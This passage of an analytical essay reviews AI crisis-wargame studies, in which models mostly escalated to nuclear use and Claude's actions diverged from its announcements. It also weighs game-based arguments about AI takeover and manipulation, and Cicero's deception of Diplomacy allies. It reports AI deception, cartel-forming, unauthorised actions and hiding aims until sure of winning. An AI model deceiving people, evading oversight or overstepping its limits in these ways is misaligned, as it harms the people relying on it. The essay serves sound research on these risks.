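The first two rows leave out games between copies of the same model.

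Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The 95% may be slightly too high, because it seems to count every action at level 450 or above, and two of those actions are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if these came from three different games with no nuclear use, the rate would be 81%.

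Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or 6.9% of the time.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. For actions between levels 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. However, according to his detailed account of a turn, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted. A false announcement could therefore mislead an opponent about later turns but not about the current one.

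### What the rules and briefings encouraged

Payne's scoring discouraged concessions. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two levels, and a side with a large enough lead in territory won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner.

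Another rule rewarded the first use of nuclear weapons. A strategic nuclear threat had a level of 850 but counted as only 350 until one side used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent at level 100, the threat created a gap of 250 before that point and 750 afterwards, so it gained roughly three times as much territory. The models saw how territory changed each turn, so they could learn that escalation worked.

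The briefings also discouraged backing down. One told the models that their allies were watching and that backing down would look like weakness. A model that refused to concede under these conditions may simply have been following a winning strategy. But the rules can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played under the same scoring and mostly held back in its open-ended games, even though it lost all four that it played against rivals. The models must therefore differ in how readily they escalate.

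The effect of deadlines is harder to interpret. Claude won every open-ended game but a third of its deadline games, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three quarters of its deadline games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games against rivals, there would have been about a 3% chance of all six being in deadline games. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently in deadline games, with the median of its highest level in each game rising from 175 to 900.

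But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that the enemy planned to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. One game helps a little, because it had a 15-turn deadline but concerned mining rights rather than national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached levels between 450 and 725 in it, but never went above 450 in an open-ended game. However, the mining briefing also said that the winner would take everything, which could have had the same effect as the deadline.

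### A crisis without a set aim

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, describes a game in which models mostly avoided escalation. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, Red also had tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again de-escalated. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

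They ran each version only a few times. But if 95% of all crisis games led to nuclear use, three games in a row without it would happen only about once in 8,000 tries. So a few games without nuclear use are enough to show that Payne's rate doesn't apply to every crisis game, but not to explain why.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets, not on the model's disposition. They admit their runs can't settle this, because their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players had no set goals and could invent their own moves. The method of judging probably differed too, since a fixed formula can't score a move that nobody listed in advance.

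Lamparth and colleagues had already found that instructions affect how models act in a simulated crisis. One comparison added three presidential priorities to the briefing: protecting US service members, limiting damage to the ships and, last, avoiding escalation. With these added, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per hundred, and GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire. Each version had 80 simulated games, so this is firmer evidence than League and Dawson's, though it comes from much older models. The results suggest that telling a model to avoid escalation may not be enough if another goal ranks higher.

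Changes that should not matter can also affect models' decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

### Data about models or about states

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives wars. Human players bring their careers, beliefs and tolerance for risk to a wargame, and afterwards they can explain their reasoning. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) adds that models don't bring personal grudges to a game and that nobody knows how to make them forget things the way people do. Payne did try to imitate forgetting in his game, by showing models only the last five turns in full while reminding them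 of major betrayals for longer.

Panda and Reddie think models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less about how to back down appears in them. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in print. The Decoder quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, as saying that it is almost as if AI "understands escalation, but not de-escalation". She too suspects that the training texts contribute to this.

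This can't be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's models found ways out and two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear use for 40 turns. Models may have learned both kinds of behaviour, with the game influencing which one appears. Later training may also matter. Payne hypothesises that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained until it faced certain defeat, though Panda and Reddie misdescribe him as suggesting that such training makes models escalate. Rivera and colleagues' results fit Payne's hypothesis, but the evidence is limited because they tested only one model without this training.

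League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal little about how people would fight. They still consider the models worth studying, because people and AI may make future decisions together, and military staffs already use language models to draft plans. To learn how dangerous that might be, researchers would need to observe what officials do with a model's advice, which none of these experiments did.

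The experiments also don't show whether a model would outplay a human government. Claude won two thirds of its games, but against two other models, one of which rarely retaliated in open-ended games. Lamparth and colleagues compared the actions that models and experts chose, but not how well those actions worked. And a government that gained a disputed province through nuclear strikes might not consider that a victory.

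Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, argue that language models are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning. These crisis games neither support nor refute that claim. Matlin and colleagues also reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and called for more research on safety, because the games could influence major decisions. One safeguard would be an auditable safety case, a written argument that a game is reliable enough for the decision it will inform, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. For a game like Payne's, the evidence should include repeated runs with different wording, scoring and judges.

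Studies of AI behaviour in simulated crises should also compare their results with real events. *GPS-Bench* (2026) notes that studies of simulated states generally don't check whether the states behave as the historical record suggests they would. It cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people, 15 of which checked their results only for plausibility.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

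Researchers could use one crisis and vary four features of the game: whether a side has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, whether players choose from a menu, whether there is a deadline, and whether the scoring rewards escalation or penalises nuclear use. Two settings for each feature would produce 16 versions. Playing each version 12 times would take 192 games per model, with 96 games at each setting of each feature. This would give slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a fall in nuclear use from 50% to 30% of games. The same judge should rule on every game.

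If escalation comes mainly from the model's disposition, some models should escalate more than others in nearly all 16 versions. If it comes mainly from the aim or the scoring, nuclear use should change with that feature in every model. Researchers could test the influence of training texts separately by training a copy of an open model on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, then checking whether it escalated less than the original in the same games.

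Human teams should play too. There would not be enough experts for all 16 versions, but they could play the two in which the models' behaviour differed most. If people ordered to settle the dispute also resorted to nuclear weapons, the models' escalation would seem less peculiar to AI. Some teams could play against models without knowing it, which would give researchers direct evidence of whether humans or models play better.

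## How game results are used in arguments about manipulation and takeover

No experiment has tested whether an AI system could outwit a real government. People who argue that AI could one day manipulate or overpower humanity therefore often cite games, where machines have beaten the best humans. Some critics also cite games, including chess games in which the machine starts without its queen.

### Whether human skill is a ceiling

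In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop. One is "strategizing", the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. Another is "social manipulation", which might allow an isolated AI to talk its guards into releasing it. Game results can support his view as follows:

1. Programs have overtaken the best humans at chess, Go and poker, in the case of Go about a decade before many experts expected it.
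2. The best humans were therefore well below the limit of possible skill at these games.
3. Strategy and persuasion in the real world also depend on planning and on predicting other people, and humans are probably no closer to the limit there.
4. So a machine could become a far better strategist and manipulator than any human.

Bostrom concluded more modestly from chess that a program can play it superbly with a specialised algorithm and no general intelligence. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's argument about manipulation does not rely on games. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes him telling CNN that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation "because it would have learned that from us". The persuasion experiments fit Hinton's explanation better than the one based on games, since the models in those experiments had learned mostly from human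 text.

The first two steps are well supported, but the third is doubtful. Tic-tac-toe also involves planning and predicting an opponent, yet a careful child can play it perfectly, so no machine can play it better. How far a machine could surpass people at a task depends on how much room for improvement the task leaves, and we can't infer from chess how much room diplomacy leaves. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* argues that games are closed worlds, but this doesn't settle the matter because open rules could leave either more or less room for skill.

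The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real-world tasks at which AI could outperform trained humans by as much as it does in chess. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They offered both predictions as tests that could prove their argument wrong.

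Both predictions look less secure than they did in 2025. An AI system has since won a Metaculus forecasting cup, though that win doesn't show how it would compare with a trained team. Models have also out-persuaded debate champions, but mostly on policy questions where listeners lost nothing by changing their minds. The quiz experiment came closer to a test, because people lost money by accepting wrong answers, but only one of its two models clearly beat the paid humans.

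### Long plans in an unpredictable world

A machine could plan far better than any human and still gain little from it. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and that an AI with long-term goals may be possible. But they argue that against such an AI, people would have the help of AI tools with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, and could check each piece of the tools' work on its own merits.

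Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. A takeover would require AI systems with long-term goals to dominate such contests. Barak and Edelman doubt this would happen, mainly because events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. Elaborate weather models easily beat rules of thumb for the next few days, but not for a date months away. If the effects of a company's decisions become just as unpredictable after a few years, a brilliant planner will predict them only about as well as an ordinary one.

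They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, along with the men's later occupations and yearly earnings.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
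| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. The test can't identify that group, because its scale stops at 9, two standard deviations above the mean. Their argument still holds, because even the chief executives of large firms average well below 9.

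The same figures also partly support the other side. Among chief executives, average scores rise with the size of the firm, which suggests that the skill does help. All of these men are also within the normal human range, so comparing mayors with doctors reveals little about a machine that is as far above both as a chess engine is above a grandmaster.

Barak and Edelman object on technical grounds that learning by trial and error gets much harder as plans get longer. If each action had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system would reach its reward in 36% of 20-step attempts. With 200 steps, it would succeed only about once in 28,500 attempts, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

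In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts used pinball to illustrate the limits of prediction. If each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's estimated position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to about the width of the ball in 12 bounces. Greater intelligence would not help a player predict the bounce after that, because nobody could measure the starting position accurately enough.

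However, a good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, steadies it and shoots again, so there is no need to predict 12 bounces. A strategist can likewise keep several options open and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. This skill would still be valuable in an unpredictable world, and a system that thinks faster could revise its plans more often.

Results since 2022 have weakened part of Barak and Edelman's case. They expected nearly all of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals, but companies have since put agents in charge of shops for months. The uneven results of those shops, and of simulated ones, still fit the claim that AI is not strongest at long-range planning, though nobody has yet run the contest between the two firms.

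The other weak point is the assumption that people's AI tools will reliably help them. If people used copies of an AI to watch over it, the copies could miss its mistakes, just as Anthropic's two shop agents failed to catch each other's.

### Being sure of losing without knowing how

Critics of takeover scenarios often ask how exactly an AI would defeat humanity. One answer is that nobody needs to know. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, compare a conflict between humans and a superintelligence to a game between the best human chess players and a modern engine, which would not even be close. Their argument runs roughly like this:

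1. Someone who plays a strong chess engine can be sure of losing without foreseeing its moves.
2. The difference in skill is enough to justify that certainty.
3. A superintelligence would be as far above people in a real conflict as engines are above them at chess.
4. So people should expect to lose to a hostile superintelligence, even if nobody can say how it would win.

The first step is right, because a human who could predict each of the engine's moves could play as well as the engine. It is also a good answer to anyone who won't take the danger seriously without a detailed plan.

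An engine can also win without understanding everything better than people do. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that people can easily construct positions that they judge more accurately than Stockfish, a leading engine. Yet Stockfish is rated about 3,700, and Magnus Carlsen's peak, the human record, is 2,882, which in theory makes Stockfish a 100-to-1 favourite against him at his best. A blind spot matters only if an opponent can steer the game into it. Amateurs have exploited one in superhuman Go programs, but only after researchers found it by training another program against a frozen copy of KataGo. People might find similar weaknesses in a hostile AI if they had a copy to practise against before the conflict began.

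The second step leaves out that both sides in chess start with the same pieces. The blogger titotal raised this objection in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In reply, titotal, an amateur, beat Stockfish when it played without its queen.

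### Chess with a queen or a knight missing

Chess players call such a handicap "odds", and their rating system makes it possible to estimate how much skill a missing piece offsets. The system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − own rating) / 400</sup>)

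titotal has a rating of about 1,100, and Stockfish 14 an estimated 3,549. The difference is 2,449, which is about 6.12 when divided by 400, and 10<sup>6.12</sup> is about 1.3 million. With equal pieces, titotal should therefore score about one point in 1.3 million games.

With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops removed instead, titotal won two games and lost two. With a rook removed, titotal won one game in about 50, and with a knight removed, titotal lost all of the few games played. In normal chess, a player who scores 90% is about 380 rating points stronger than the opponent. The missing queen therefore made up for a gap of roughly 2,800 points, although ten games give only a rough estimate.

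titotal's method was to play safely and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After trading all the bishops and knights, the count would be 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left for setting traps.

Stockfish was not built for this kind of game, however. It looks for the move that works best against the strongest reply, so it won't play a worse move to fool an amateur. Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas, to play with pieces missing. Lichess, the website where these bots play, says they constantly try to exploit human play. According to the chess writer Matthew Sadler, they create and maintain tension, and often accept an even worse position to do so.

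The results in the table come from four sources. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports the games against Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two. The forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) gives the record of other top players. The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the results for a queen against a knight come from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

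| Leela plays without | Human opponents | Type of game | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes per player) | 16 | 88% |
| A knight | Other players in the world top 50 | Blitz | 80 | 96% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | Classical (90 minutes or more per player) | 31 | 71% |
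| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | Felix Xie, an International Master | Blitz | 57 | 56% |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | 34 | 41% |

The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2,166. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71% is about 155 points stronger than the opposition, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2,321. Nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy, as measured with Stockfish. In blitz, the same bot performed like a player rated 2,909. It moved at blitz speed in both kinds of game, so the humans' extra time to think seems to account for the difference of almost 600 points.

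The engine's design matters too. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against its bot that plays without a queen. That is more than 1,000 rating points above titotal, who easily beat Stockfish with the same handicap. The time limits, rather than the engines' design, may explain part of this difference.

A handicap is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who now runs the Leela bots, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

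These results should worry anyone who relies on a large lead in resources. Gwern's *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2020 report of the grandmaster David Smerdon beating the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. Five years later, top players were losing badly to Leela in blitz with the same advantage, and Leela's developers say it now clearly beats grandmasters in longer games even when it starts without a rook. But Xiong still beat it when the handicap was a queen for a knight, and humans won five games in Jerusalem. Predicting that a player will lose therefore requires knowing the size of the handicap as well as the difference in skill.

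Nobody knows either number for a conflict with a superintelligence. Chess ratings are based on millions of recorded games between people, and there is no comparable record for skill at gaining power. The exchange rate could also be very different from the one in chess.

Some differences between chess and real conflict favour the more intelligent side. An AI with few resources could bribe officials, or earn money and rent more computers. A chess player who starts without a queen can't win over the opponent's pieces and usually doesn't get the queen back. titotal accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all help the AI. Readers of the essay added that a hostile AI would hide its aims until it was sure of winning, so people might not realise that a contest had begun.

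Other differences favour people. A chess player can't switch off the opponent, but an AI depends on electricity and servers that people control. People could also use weaker AI systems that they trust more. The Leela bots had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers improved them along the way, but nobody can rehearse a takeover of real governments and start again after a failure.

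A one-time conflict would also depend more on luck. A LessWrong comment on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues that, under great uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence might matter only on average over a very long time, and so might not decide a single struggle. In poker, for example, the better player can be behind after thousands of hands. However, an AI that could wait for a good opportunity, or make many small attempts without anyone noticing, would not have to depend on one uncertain event.

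### Whether Cicero was honest

A takeover would probably require deception, and Park and colleagues use Cicero, the Diplomacy program, as their main example of how an AI might learn it. Their paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. Its argument can be put this way:

1. Meta tried to make Cicero honest.
2. Cicero nevertheless misled its allies.
3. It did so because its makers had trained it to win, and misleading people helped it win.
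4. So training an AI to win can produce manipulation that its makers tried to prevent.

Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own. They found several examples of deception in the records of Cicero's games.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would help defend that sea against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It also agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault kept it offline for ten minutes, it told a player,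 "I am on the phone with my gf".

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. By Meta's account, filters keep Cicero's messages consistent with its intents, so a promise should reflect its plan at the time. If the plan changes before the turn ends, Cicero breaks a promise that was accurate when made. Meta later replied to the criticism by saying its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a Futurism article reposted by Prophecy Update (2024).

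The rules of Diplomacy invite deception. Players can lie, no authority enforces their agreements, and each is trying to win alone, so an alliance that helps two players early on later becomes an obstacle to both. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) calls deception crucial to gaining territory and winning. People who play Diplomacy have accepted that other players may deceive them, unlike customers who ask a company's chatbot for advice.

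Meta's explanation fits some examples better than others. Cicero could have changed its plan after agreeing to keep troops out. But a change of plan can't explain the North Sea example, as Park and colleagues point out, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. One possible explanation is that the honesty training matched messages to the orders Cicero planned to give, which would not have covered a promise to help if someone attacked. The girlfriend message had nothing to do with orders either. It may have come from the messages between people that Cicero's language model learned from, since people sometimes leave a game to take a phone call.

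This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because Meta trained Cicero's language model to imitate human players, not to win. The goal of winning affected the messages only indirectly, through a planner that could abandon agreements and a filter that blocked messages that might hurt Cicero's position. Cicero therefore shows that combining honest-sounding messages with a planner designed to win can produce deception, but it is weaker evidence that a system trained to win will learn to lie.

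Other experiments in the same paper support that claim more directly. When Facebook's researchers rewarded their bargaining agents for the deals they reached, the agents learned to show interest in items they did not value and then give them up as a supposed concession. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games, agents trained purely for reward achieved their goals most often and behaved unethically most often. In both cases, the reward directly affected the agents' choices, and nobody had told them to deceive.

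Cicero was not an especially skilled or frequent liar. Courthouse News quotes Park as saying it had become "a master of deception", but Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often it broke its promises in 24 games with people.

| Who made the promise | To whom | Messages in which a promise was later broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 0.76% |
| People | Cicero | 1.2% |
| People | People | 1.5% |

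Only about half of the broken promises the software flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones, so the ranking of the figures is more reliable than their size. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and that its strength was knowing which moves to make.

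Whether deception benefits a player also depends on how other players respond. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* studied simpler Diplomacy programs that agreed on joint plans. Programs that broke their agreements did well at first, but their advantage shrank greatly when other players punished them. A developer who wants an honest negotiator could therefore filter its messages and also train it with partners who remember broken promises.

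Meta's defence that Cicero could only play Diplomacy is a good one for Cicero, but it doesn't apply to general AI systems, which people can use for almost anything. A general model, for example, organised the vending-machine cartel.

Even so, taking power requires much more than misleading an opponent. Park and colleagues worry that an AI might behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards, and they cite simulated organisms that evolved to reproduce slowly only while researchers were testing them. This behaviour helped the organisms survive the test but was not part of a larger plan. Cicero's deceptions lasted for part of a game, and the other players expected to be lied to. In 2026, AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorisation. This shows that general systems can overstep their limits outside games, but not that they could keep control against people trying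 to stop them.
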